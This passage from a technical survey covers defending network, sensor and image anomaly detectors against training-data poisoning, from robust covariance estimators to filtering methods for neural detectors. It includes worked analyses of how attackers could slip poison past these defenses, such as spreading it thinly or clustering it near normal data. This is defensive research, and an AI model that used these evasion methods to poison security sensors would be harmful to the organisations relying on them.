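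Both parts assume that most clients are clean, so they don't help against an attack that persists at most sites. The distance check could also flag sites whose traffic is legitimately different, so it probably works best for similar devices, such as many cameras of the same type. The university web servers had only about 3% of their normal models in common, so an honest site could look as unusual as a poisoned one. Screening contributions with an elliptic envelope, which the next section explains, has the same problem.

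### The cost of attacking many sites

Cretu and colleagues assumed that persistent attacks on many sites would require significant resources, such as a large number of source addresses. Ciocarlie considered botnets of up to 350,000 machines and argued that such an attack would still require significant resources. If the attacker used the same machines against several sites, the sites might notice the shared addresses.

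This argument looks weak, at least for Anagram, because the attack needs so few packets. Sending one packet in each of 100 slices to 1,000 sites takes 100,000 packets, or about 150 MB if they are full-sized. Spread over 300 hours, that is one packet every 11 seconds. A botnet of 350,000 machines could send each packet from a different address, so the sites would find no addresses in common. An attacker who doesn't know which sites belong to the group could send the poison to every site that runs the targeted software. The same attack on PAYL would take 11 million packets, at 110 per slice.

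The remaining work is mostly labor, such as finding the sites, adapting the attack to them and keeping it going for two weeks. This work seems to be getting easier. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers who use AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which lets them attack faster and more persistently at low cost.

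The warning is relevant to the 2008 assumption because a tool that keeps probing many sites with the same exploit could put that exploit into most time slices at all of them, even if nobody intends to poison a sensor. The agency's warning is not about poisoned training data, however, and it stresses that none of the weaknesses involved are new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the tools search exhaustively and are cheap to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

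Noisy attacks could even help cross-sanitization, as long as some sites receive them only briefly and can pass on a useful abnormal model. But threat analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build custom software and malware for each target. If the attack traffic also differs from site to site, a peer's abnormal model may contain too little of the traffic a site receives to match it.

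## Robust estimates of mean and covariance

Voting and cross-sanitization remove suspect items before the sensor learns from them. Sensors that work with averages, such as PAYL, can also replace the mean and standard deviation with robust estimates, which a few bad items cannot shift far.

### Ten readings

Suppose a sensor's training data consists of ten readings: 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 30 and 30. The two 30s are poison. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is about 8.5. A common test divides each reading's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and flags scores above a cutoff. With the cutoff of 2.5 that Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) use in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, the test flags neither 30, because each scores about 1.9.

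The poison raised the mean and the standard deviation, which lowered its own score. Statisticians call this masking. More extreme poison would be no easier to catch, because the standard deviation grows with it. Two identical outliers among ten readings can't score above 1.9, even if each has a value of one million. In a large data set, a share ε of identical outliers can score at most √((1 − ε)/ε), which is below 2.5 once ε exceeds about 14%.

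The robust version of the test uses the median, which is the middle value, and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_i \left| x_i - \operatorname{median}_j(x_j) \right|$$

The constant makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when the data follows a bell curve. Here the median is 10. Four readings lie at distance 0 from it, four at distance 1 and two at distance 20, so the median distance is 1 and the MAD is about 1.48. Each reading of 30 now scores 13.5.

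An attacker can respond with milder poison. If both 30s become 13s, the median and the MAD stay the same, and each 13 scores 2.0. The test accepts them, so the mean of the accepted readings is 10.6 instead of 10. The attacker may be able to repeat this each time the sensor retrains.

The trimmed mean is a simpler alternative. It drops an equal share of readings from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end gives 10.3, but dropping only one leaves a 30 in the data and gives 12.6. (Neural networks can apply a similar idea during training, also the subject of a later section.)

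### What a breakdown point promises

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad item can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is practically 0% in a large data set. The breakdown point is about 50% for the median and the MAD, and for the trimmed mean it is roughly the share dropped from each end.

A high breakdown point keeps the error finite, but the error can still be large. The table assumes that legitimate readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that all the poison has the same value, the most extreme that a cutoff of 2.5 allows.

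| Share of poison | Shift of the median | Farthest poison that passes, median and MAD | Farthest poison that passes, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.8 | No limit |
| 30% | 0.57 | 5.2 | No limit |
| 40% | 0.97 | 8.2 | No limit |

With 40% poison, the data is still below the breakdown point, but an attack eight standard deviations from normal passes.

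Robust scores could help PAYL. In the earlier example of an attack 20 standard deviations from normal, a byte value's contribution to the score fell from 20 to 3.0 when one in ten training packets was an attack. With the median and the MAD, it would fall only to about 17. But the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the values are identical. Most byte values never occur in a typical text request, so their median and MAD would both be zero. A harmless packet containing one of these bytes could then get a very large score, limited only by the constant α in PAYL's formula.

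A breakdown point depends on the fraction of bad items, regardless of when they arrive. As a result, robust estimates and the micro-model vote have opposite weaknesses. One attack packet in each of 100 slices can get an attack through the vote, but 100 packets among www1's 2.3 million barely move a median. If an attacker instead sends 900,000 packets within an hour, those packets make up 28% of the total. Simple voting would still remove them because they reach only one or two slices, but an estimate with a breakdown point of 25% could fail.

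This comparison applies only to sensors that use averages, so it does not apply to Anagram. For PAYL, the relevant share is that among packets of similar length.

### Measuring distance across several channels

Some anomalies appear only in the combination of several measurements. Suppose temperature and pressure usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading with temperature two standard deviations above average and pressure two below looks unremarkable in each channel, but the combination is very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

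$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each channel and the covariance of each pair of channels. The unusual reading has a distance of 8.9, while a reading with both channels two standard deviations above average has a distance of only 2.1.

When *p* channels jointly follow a normal distribution, the squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. Therefore, 97.5% of clean readings fall within the usual cutoff, $\sqrt{\chi^2_{p,0.975}}$. This cutoff is 2.72 for two channels and 4.36 for nine.

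Masking affects this distance too. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes a new production line at Philips, where engineers took nine measurements of each of 677 metal parts for television sets. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance showed only a few isolated outliers. Robust distances showed that parts 491 to 565, about 11% of the total, clearly deviated from the rest as a group. These parts came from one stretch of production, so a vote among models trained on different time slices might also have found them.

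### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust distances in that example came from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. It searches for the *h* items, out of *n*, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space a cloud of points takes up, so the MCD finds the most compact subset of size *h*. The mean of this subset estimates the center, and its covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, estimates the spread.

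Checking every subset would take far too long. The FAST-MCD algorithm of 1999 instead improves a subset through concentration steps, as Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) explain in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*. Each step computes the mean and covariance of the current subset, measures the distance of all *n* items from that mean, and takes the *h* closest as the new subset. The determinant never increases, so the process converges, though not necessarily to the best subset overall.

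FAST-MCD tries many starting points. For each one, it draws *p* + 1 items at random, computes their mean and covariance, and selects the *h* items closest to that mean. It takes two concentration steps from each start, keeps the ten subsets with the smallest covariance determinants, and repeats the steps on those until they stop changing.

A random start works best if it draws no poisoned points. If 20% of the data is poisoned, the chance of this is 51% for two channels, 0.9% for 20 channels, and about one in 88,000 for 50 channels. A newer version, DetMCD, replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates.

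The breakdown point is about (*n* − *h*)/*n*, so it is close to 50% if *h* is just over half of the items and 25% if *h* is three quarters of them. But a small *h* wastes clean data. Hubert and colleagues report an efficiency of 6% for the variance estimates with two channels and *h* at half of the items. These estimates therefore need about 17 times as much clean data as the ordinary estimates for the same precision.

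A final reweighting step recovers much of this loss. It computes every item's distance from the first MCD estimate, drops those beyond the chi-square cutoff, and recalculates the mean and covariance from the rest. In the same example, this raises the efficiency to 45.5%.

The cutoff is better suited to cleaning training data than to raising alarms. Even if the data fits a bell curve perfectly, the cutoff rejects 2.5% of clean items. On www1's 775,000 test packets, it would produce more than 19,000 false alerts, compared with 776 for sanitized Anagram.

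### Channels that barely vary

The 50% breakdown point also requires that fewer than *h* readings have exactly the same value in any one channel, a condition that sensor data often violates. If *h* or more readings share a value, their covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, so the MCD selects them, and any reading with a different value in that channel counts as infinitely far away.

An attacker can exploit this. Suppose 400 of 1,000 readings come from an idle machine with one channel at exactly zero, and *h* is 500. The attacker only has to replace 100 other readings with ones that are also zero in that channel. The formula in Hubert and colleagues' review gives a breakdown point of 10% for such data.

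Strongly correlated channels cause a milder version of the problem. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) tests robust methods on the Server Machine Dataset, which records processor load, memory use, network traffic and other server measurements. Many of these are so strongly correlated that the covariance matrix is nearly singular, meaning that its determinant is close to zero. Small changes in the selected subset then have a large effect on the determinant, which makes detection unstable and causes more missed anomalies. This is useful evidence about real server data, but the anomalies are not poison designed to mislead the estimate.

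### Poison close to the majority

Robust estimates work best against poison that is both rare and far from the normal data, as thinly spread attack packets often are. The MCD leaves such packets out of its subset, and the reweighting step rejects them because of their distance.

Poison inside the cutoff stays in the data, but a small amount has little effect on a single round of training. If 1% of readings lie 2.7 standard deviations from the center in the same direction, they shift the mean by less than 0.03 standard deviations. The sensor would have accepted these readings anyway, so the attacker gains only a slight shift in the boundary.

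A tight cluster near the majority can do more damage. Suppose legitimate readings from one channel follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 30% of the data is poison with a value of exactly 2. With *h* set to half the data, the MCD selects the half with the smallest variance. The lowest-variance half made up only of legitimate readings has a variance of 0.33. The poison together with the legitimate readings around it has a variance of 0.26, so the MCD selects that half and estimates the center at about 1.7.

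Reweighting brings the estimate back to about 0.8, but the ordinary mean would have been off by only 0.6. This doesn't contradict the 50% breakdown point, since the error is still bounded. According to Hubert and colleagues, DetMCD is less sensitive than FAST-MCD to outliers concentrated at a point. But here the poisoned half has the smallest determinant, so a better search would not solve the problem.

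A larger *h* makes this kind of capture harder but lowers the breakdown point, and a site rarely knows how much of its data is bad. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) proposes choosing *h* from the data. Its simulations use 10% and 30% contamination and include outliers that form clusters or nearly coincide. Those are the right cases to test, but the data is artificial. An attacker who can add training data might also be able to influence the choice of *h*, as with the automatic vote threshold.

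### When single channels are corrupted

The MCD keeps or drops whole readings, which works poorly when faults or tampering affect one channel at a time. If a sensor has 20 channels and 5% of the values in each are wrong, independently of the other channels, 64% of the readings contain at least one wrong value, so no subset of half the readings is clean.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, address this with a version that flags individual values, or cells, and keeps the rest of the reading. It chooses the mean, the covariance and the set of flagged cells together, by minimizing

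$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ln|\Sigma_i| + p_i \ln 2\pi + d_i^2 \right) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} q_j f_j$$

For reading *i*, $p_i$ is the number of unflagged cells, $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of their channels, and $d_i$ is the Mahalanobis distance computed from those channels alone. The first sum measures how poorly the unflagged cells fit a bell curve. The second adds a penalty $q_j$ for each of the $f_j$ flagged cells in channel *j*, to keep the method from flagging too many.

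At least three quarters of the cells in every channel must stay unflagged, because otherwise two channels might have too few readings in common for the method to estimate their covariance. With this minimum, the estimates of center and spread can withstand bad values in up to about 25% of each channel's cells, even if most readings contain at least one bad value.

This limit applies to each channel separately, which matters if an attacker controls a single sensor. Falsifying one of 20 channels for a third of the training period corrupts less than 2% of all cells but 33% of that channel's cells, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker can also spread a deviation over many channels so that no single cell looks unusual, which the ordinary MCD is better at catching.

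Both versions already appear in detectors that learn from possibly contaminated examples. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses them to estimate the mean and covariance of the features that a neural network extracts from training samples. The paper covers AI-related content, so it provides little evidence of how well they would work on sensor readings.

### Why many dimensions cause trouble

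Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend the MCD for up to about 20 dimensions, when there are more than five items per dimension. PAYL uses 256 byte frequencies, which always add up to 1, so their covariance matrix is singular even without an attack. A regularized version of the MCD avoids the singularity by mixing in a fixed matrix, and Hubert and colleagues report that it performs well in simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

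A site could also take the median of each measurement separately, but the small errors add up across measurements. Suppose a sensor records 256 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of the items are poison with a value of 1 in every measurement. Each median shifts by 0.14, for a total error of 0.14 × √256, or about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary mean.

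Removing the most distant items would not help either. The poison lies at a distance of √256, or 16, from the center. A clean item typically lies just as far away, because its small random deviations in 256 measurements add up. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) show in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the error of the coordinatewise median can grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, and so can the error that remains after removing distant items.

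### Filtering along directions of excess variance

All of the poison in this example lies in the same direction from the center. The deviations of clean items point in random directions and largely cancel out. Along the line from the center to the poison, the clean data has a variance of 1, while the poisoned data has a variance of about 24.

This is unavoidable for an attacker who wants to shift the mean. To move it by δ with a share ε of the items, the poison must lie an average of δ/ε away in that direction, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance. The spectral filter uses this fact. Diakonikolas, Kamath and four colleagues introduced it in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It works as follows:

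1. Compute the mean and covariance of the data, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to what clean data should have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each item lies from the center in that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more items than clean data would produce, and remove those items.
4. Return to step 1.

The filter inevitably removes some clean items. But if its assumptions hold, more than two thirds of the items it removes in each round are outliers, so the data keeps getting cleaner.

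The error bound depends on what the site can assume about its clean data. The table omits constant factors, and the first row also omits logarithmic factors in the number of items.

| Clean data | Error of the estimated mean | Items needed for *p* dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Known covariance, extreme values no more common than under a bell curve | ε√log(1/ε) | *p*/ε² |
| Variance of at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | (*p*/ε) log *p* |

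Neither error grows with the number of dimensions. With 1% poison and a standard deviation of 1, the formulas give errors of about 0.02 and 0.1. For 256 dimensions, the first error bound requires roughly 2.6 million items and the second requires 140,000. The larger number is more than all the packets www1 would have received in 300 hours, and PAYL would have to divide those packets among its payload lengths.

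Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can guarantee an error much smaller than ε, however much data it has, because an attacker can add poison that makes two slightly different clean distributions look identical.

The guarantee covers an attacker who sees all the data and replaces any items, as long as the replaced share stays below ε. It doesn't depend on when the poisoned items appear, so persistent poison has no advantage. But it requires the clean items to be independent draws from one distribution, and network traffic doesn't meet that condition. Requests depend on earlier requests, and a nightly backup looks very different from daytime browsing. The backup could create a direction of excess variance, and the filter might then remove the backup traffic.

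### How the filter performed

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) tested the filter on artificial data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 dimensions. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the ordinary mean of the clean items alone. Error grew with the number of dimensions for distance pruning, a high-dimensional median and the ordinary mean of all items.

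These results required some tuning because a straightforward implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The researchers adjusted the removal rule until it discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of outliers. A site with unlabeled traffic would have to guess that share.

They also applied the filter to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, after adding artificial noise. The filter removed most of the noise, and a plot of the remaining data again resembled a map of Europe. But it also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had few samples (only four from Turkey). The filter could likewise remove rare legitimate traffic, as the micro-model vote does.

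The filter is also of limited use for sanitization because it only has to find outliers that noticeably shift the mean, and it can leave the others in the data. That is fine for a sensor that stores averages, but if Anagram learned from the filtered data, a single remaining attack packet could be enough to hide the attack.

### A test on a distributed detector

The security company F-Secure tested several of these ideas on real data. In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, a report for the EU-funded SHERPA project, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) examined a detector of unusual program launches. Each client computer counts how often one program starts another, and a server adds up the counts. A pair is suspicious if both programs are common but the combination is rare. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021)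 gives the example of Microsoft Word opening a command prompt, which is a strong sign of a targeted phishing attack.

The detector sorts pairs into ten categories, from 1 for the most ordinary to 10 for the most anomalous. The simulated attackers tried to move a rare pair into category 1 by reporting it many times. The server combined data from 3,149 clients. The researchers tested five target pairs, which the detector had originally placed in categories 6 and 7. The table shows how many of the five reached category 1 or 2.

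| How the server combined the counts | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, top 10% dropped | 5 | 5 | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean, top 30% dropped | 2 | 5 | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean, top 50% dropped | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The median's breakdown point of 50% did not protect against ten attackers, even though they were only 0.3% of the clients. The median evidently covered only the clients that reported a given target pair, and only one to five honest clients had reported each one, so the attackers were a majority. Including zeros from all the other clients would not have solved the problem, because the median would then be zero for almost every pair.

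The robust methods also changed the detector when there was no attack. Among pairs that were common before or after the change, the median moved pairs by an average of 0.92 categories, and the 50% trimmed mean moved them by an average of 1.13.

Marchal and colleagues got better results by screening whole contributions. They summarized each client's data in 18 numbers, using the category's share of all launches and the share of its most frequent pair for each category from 2 to 10. They then fitted an elliptic envelope to data from clients they presumed honest. This method estimates a center and a covariance, often with the MCD, and rejects anything outside an ellipsoid around the center. A contamination setting determines what share of the training data falls outside.

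With this setting at 0.05, the envelope found all 1,000 poisoned contributions in each of five tests of the attack described above. When the researchers divided the attack among 5, 10, 20 or 50 clients, the envelope missed only one poisoned contribution, in one of the tests with 50 clients. Screening also changed the detector much less than the median did, by an average of 0.14 categories.

However, this setting rejected 6.1% of honest contributions in a separate test. For a three-month trial with more than 40,000 contributions a day, Marchal and colleagues used a setting of 0.001, and the envelope rejected only 0.05% to 0.2% of contributions each day. They did not repeat the divided-attack test at 0.001. In an earlier, smaller test, the envelope had caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned contributions, which is encouraging but doesn't show what happens when many clients share an attack.

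The attackers in these tests also did not try to evade the envelope. One target pair needed about 15,000 extra launches to reach category 1. Split among 50 clients, that is about 300 each, and the envelope caught all 50. An attacker with 1,000 clients would need only 15 launches from each, which might look normal. Controlling that many clients would be expensive because the attacker would have to hack them or buy licenses.

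As with the vote and the spectral filter, some of the rejected data was unusual but legitimate. Of 20 clients that the envelope repeatedly rejected during the trial, five were servers running maintenance tasks and four ran rare software that launches many programs. Two were undergoing authorized security tests, and the researchers were glad to exclude those because the detector should not learn attack behavior as normal.

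The envelope worked for the full three months without retraining. Marchal and colleagues see this as a security advantage, because attackers get fewer chances to poison it. But they fitted the envelope to about 250,000 presumed-clean contributions from one week in June. At a setting of 0.001, only about 250 of these could fall outside it. If more than 250 had already been poisoned, the envelope would have classified at least some of them as normal.

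## Filtering and trimming training data for learned detectors

Robust means and covariances suit sensors that summarize data in a few averages. Many newer detectors are neural networks, which adjust thousands or millions of parameters to reduce a loss. The loss measures how badly the network fits each item. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each item and reconstructs it, and its loss is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. These networks have no mean to replace with a median, so the usual defense is to remove the training items with the highest loss.

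### Fit, drop and refit

The basic loop fits the detector to all the data, drops the items with the highest anomaly scores, and refits the detector on the rest. Cordier, Missaoui and Gutierrez (2022), in *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks*, tested a single pass of this loop, which they call SROC. They used MVTec AD, a standard set of product photographs, and replaced 20% of the healthy training images in 13 categories with images of defective items. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turned each image into a list of numbers, called features, and four simple detectors learned from these features.

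The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability (in percent) that it scores a random defective image above a random healthy one. PaDiM applies the Mahalanobis distance to small regions of an image, and PatchCore applies the nearest-neighbor distance to such regions.

| Detector | AUC, clean training data | AUC, 20% defective | AUC after dropping 20% | Share of defective images dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
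| Nearest neighbors | 91.0 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.2 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 81.1% |
| PaDiM | 97.2 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 71.5% |
| PatchCore | 97.5 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 75.2% |

With the Mahalanobis detector, the loop cut contamination from 20% to about 5% and recovered half of the lost AUC. The other detectors had lost less AUC and gained little from the loop. Dropping 40% of the images removed 91% to 94% of the defective ones, but more than half of the dropped images were healthy, and AUC fell for all four detectors.

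Repeating the loop amounts to minimizing a trimmed loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=h}\ \sum_{i \in S} \ell_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_\theta(x_i)$ is the loss on item *i*, and *S* is the set of *h* items that the site keeps. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the sum for a given *S*, and the best *S* for a given $\theta$ is the *h* items with the lowest loss. If neither step increases the sum, the process converges, though possibly to a poor solution. The concentration steps of the MCD work the same way.

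### When the first fit has learned the poison

The loop relies on bad items still fitting badly after the model has trained on them, which is often true of simple models. In the earlier PAYL example with one attack in ten training packets, a byte value still contributes 3.0 to an attack's score and about 0.3 to a legitimate packet's, so the attacks rank highest and the loop would drop them.

The trimming loop can't start with Anagram because every training packet scores zero, so the packets can't be ranked. A large neural network can also score all its training data close to zero if it trains long enough to memorize it.

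Finding the true minimum of the trimmed loss would not necessarily help, because repeated poison is easy to fit. Suppose a site has 900 legitimate items with an average loss of 1, plus 100 identical attack items, and drops 100 items. If it drops the attacks, the total loss is 900. But if the model can memorize the attack without fitting the other items worse, the attack items add almost no loss, and dropping the 100 hardest legitimate items instead brings the total below 800. Minimizing the trimmed loss then means keeping the poison and discarding unusual legitimate data.

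Similarity among the bad items also matters for nearest-neighbor detectors. Cordier and colleagues found that their defective images were almost as far from each other as from healthy ones. For carpet photographs, the average distance was 24.6 between two defective images, 24.1 between a defective and a healthy one, and 14.7 between two healthy ones. A defective image therefore had no close neighbors to make it look normal. They note that defective images close to each other would often pass as healthy. Their detector averages the distances to the five nearest neighbors, so six identical copies of an attack would all score zero.

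*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a benchmark from August 2026, seems to show this effect. It compares eleven detectors on SWaT, a set of readings from a water-treatment testbed, after adding attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data. Detectors that rely on distances or local density degraded most, although nearest-neighbor methods had been the most robust on the product photographs. Consecutive readings from one attack are probably similar, so each injected reading has close neighbors. The benchmark also splits individual readings between training and test data, so a test reading can come from the same attack as an injected one.

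Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by its main directions of variation, was among the more stable methods, and neural networks ranked between the more and less stable ones. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

### Voting among random subsets

One way to limit memorization is to score each item with models that mostly trained on other data. Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (SRR), do this with a later form of slice-and-vote:

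1. Divide the training data at random into *K* subsets that do not overlap, and train a one-class classifier (a model of normal data only) on each.
2. Let every classifier score all the data and flag the highest-scoring γ percent.
3. Keep only the items that no classifier flagged.
4. Retrain the network that extracts features on the kept items, and repeat until its training stops improving.

A final classifier then learns from the cleaned data. The network learns features from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

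In micro-model terms, unanimity means *V* = 0. With 100 time slices, that would remove any page that even one micro-model flags. It removes less with five random subsets, because each classifier sees a fifth of the data from every period. Content that occurs 20 times has a 94% chance of reaching all five subsets, regardless of when it occurs. This helps a rarely requested page, but it equally helps an attacker who sends 20 copies within a minute. But the classifiers in SRR are usually harder to poison than Anagram, and poisoning each one may take more than one copy.

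A micro-model flags whatever exceeds the sensor's alarm threshold, which may be nothing, whereas each SRR classifier always flags γ percent. SRR therefore removes data even from a clean training set.

Unanimity did better than majority voting in Yoon and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, they treated one class of photographs as normal and mixed in images from other classes as anomalies. With 6% anomalies, AUC was 91.0 with unanimity, 89.3 with a majority vote, and 85.5 without cleaning. Cleaning the data for the classifiers but not for the network that extracts features gave 88.5, so much of the gain came from relearning the features.

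In the headline results from 2021, SRR raised AUC on CIFAR-10 with 10% anomalies from 83.6 to 89.9, and raised F1 by 22.9 points on Thyroid, a medical data set, with 2.5% anomalies. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are anomalies, with recall, the share of anomalies flagged.) With clean training data, AUC on CIFAR-10 was 92.1, so SRR recovered about three quarters of the AUC lost to contamination. Newer methods have done better.

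This improvement required discarding a lot of good data. When SRR removed 80% of the anomalies from CIFAR-10 data with 6% anomalies, only 28.2% of the images it removed were anomalies. Out of 10,000 images, it would remove 480 of the 600 anomalies and about 1,220 normal images, or 13% of the normal ones. Contamination would fall from 6% to 1.4%. That trade-off suits a detector that needs only typical images, but a network sensor might raise many false alerts if its training data lost 13% of the legitimate traffic, especially the rarer kinds.

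Performance rose clearly as the number of classifiers increased from one to a handful, then leveled off. Yoon and colleagues used five and suggest that about ten would suit most data sets. Adding classifiers provides more votes, but each classifier trains on less data. The classifiers also tend to flag the same examples. With 4% anomalies and γ at 8%, five classifiers whose decisions were independent would together flag 34% of the data, but SRR removed less than 20% of the normal images.

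Cordier and colleagues found that their single fit usually matched or beat an earlier version of SRR's filter with five classifiers. They applied that filter only once and averaged the classifiers' scores instead of requiring unanimity. Each classifier had only a fifth of an already small set of images, and the feature network was fixed, so it could not memorize the defects. An ensemble is therefore probably more useful when the features are learned from the dirty data.

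SRR works best when γ is between one and two times the true share of anomalies, but a site rarely knows that share. Yoon and colleagues suggest estimating it with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups with as little variation within each as possible. On CIFAR-10, this lowered AUC only slightly, from 91.0 to 90.6. However, the estimate comes from data that an attacker can influence, as does the automatic vote threshold.

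### Comparing models trained with and without an item

Instead of trying to prevent memorization, a filter can look for signs of it. Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2023), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, train an ensemble on overlapping time windows, so that some models have seen a given item and others haven't. The item's score is the difference between its average errors:

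$$S_i = \bar{r}_i^{\,\text{without}} - \bar{r}_i^{\,\text{with}}$$

The first term is the average error of the models trained without item *i*, and the second is the average for those trained with it. The method first rescales each model's errors to make them comparable. A typical item fits about equally well in both cases because every model has trained on many others like it, whereas an anomaly fits much better once a model has trained on it.

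This could remove poison that the basic loop would miss. Suppose an attack occurs in only one window. An Anagram sensor trained on that window has memorized the attack and scores it 0, while a sensor trained on a different window scores it close to 1. This difference makes the attack stand out.

Ulmer and colleagues tested the method on recordings of industrial machines, with background noise as loud as the machine. They used average precision to measure how well the scores separated faulty recordings from normal ones. An average precision of 1 means perfect separation. The table shows the results with PCA as the underlying model.

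| Machine | Faulty recordings | One score from all models | Error without minus error with | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 29% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Pump | 12% | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Slide rail | 25% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Valve | 11% | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The comparison beat even the model trained on clean data, since the drop in error provides information that the error alone does not. But the faults came in one to three continuous blocks, which are easier to find when each score is averaged over ten neighboring recordings. Ulmer and colleagues left isolated anomalies to later work and did not train a final detector on the cleaned data. On simulated aircraft engines, simply averaging the scores of all the models worked about as well.

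The comparison misses an attack if every window contains a copy of it, because every model has then trained on it. Anagram scores the attack 0 in both cases, so the difference is also 0. Conversely, a rare but legitimate page that appears in only one window scores as high as an attack would.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, look for a related sign earlier in training. Their method, Bopeto, trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds, before it has settled. After each round, Bopeto measures how closely each reconstruction resembles the original. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, then flags as suspect the items whose similarity changes unusually from round to round. The site doesn't have to estimate the contamination fraction.

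Across eight detectors and ten data sets, cleaning the data with Bopeto improved F1 by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal items. The gains were uneven. An autoencoder's F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.70 on one set of simulated network attacks but did not change on four of the other five non-image sets. The paper's two tables of results disagree for some simpler detectors. Bopeto also had difficulty once contamination exceeded about 23%, and it removed some items even when the data was clean. Most of the normal items it removed were in or near sparse regions of the data, so cleaning may again discard rare legitimate behavior.

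### Using suspect items as counterexamples

A filter throws away whatever the suspect items could have taught the detector. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, keep them as examples of what is not normal. Their method, LOE, uses one loss for normal items and an opposite loss for anomalies, and guesses the labels during training:

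$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[(1-y_i)\, L_n(x_i) + y_i\, L_a(x_i)\right], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \alpha N$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a suspected anomaly and 0 otherwise, and α is the assumed contamination fraction. If $L_n$ is an item's squared distance from the center of the normal data, $L_a$ can be $1/L_n$. Training then pulls normal items toward the center and pushes suspected anomalies away. Setting $L_a$ to zero gives the trimmed loss, because the suspected anomalies then have no influence.

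After each update, the method ranks items by $L_n - L_a$ and labels the top fraction α as anomalies. It scores new items with $L_n$ alone, since future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% anomalies, the detector's AUC was 91.3 without a defense, 93.5 with a filter like SRR's, and 94.9 with LOE. With clean training data, it was 95.7. Misestimating α by five percentage points lowered the AUC by at most 1.4 points.

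Wrong guesses about which training items are anomalous can do more damage with LOE than with a filter, because the detector learns to reject legitimate items instead of ignoring them. On surveillance video with 20% anomalies, LOE reduced AUC from 76.0 to 59.6, while a softer version, which weights the normal and anomaly losses equally for suspected items, raised it to 79.2. On a set of network attacks, one detector's F1 was 98.4% without a defense, 89.1% with LOE and 98.6% with the softer version. A site without labels couldn't tell whether either version had improved or harmed its detector.

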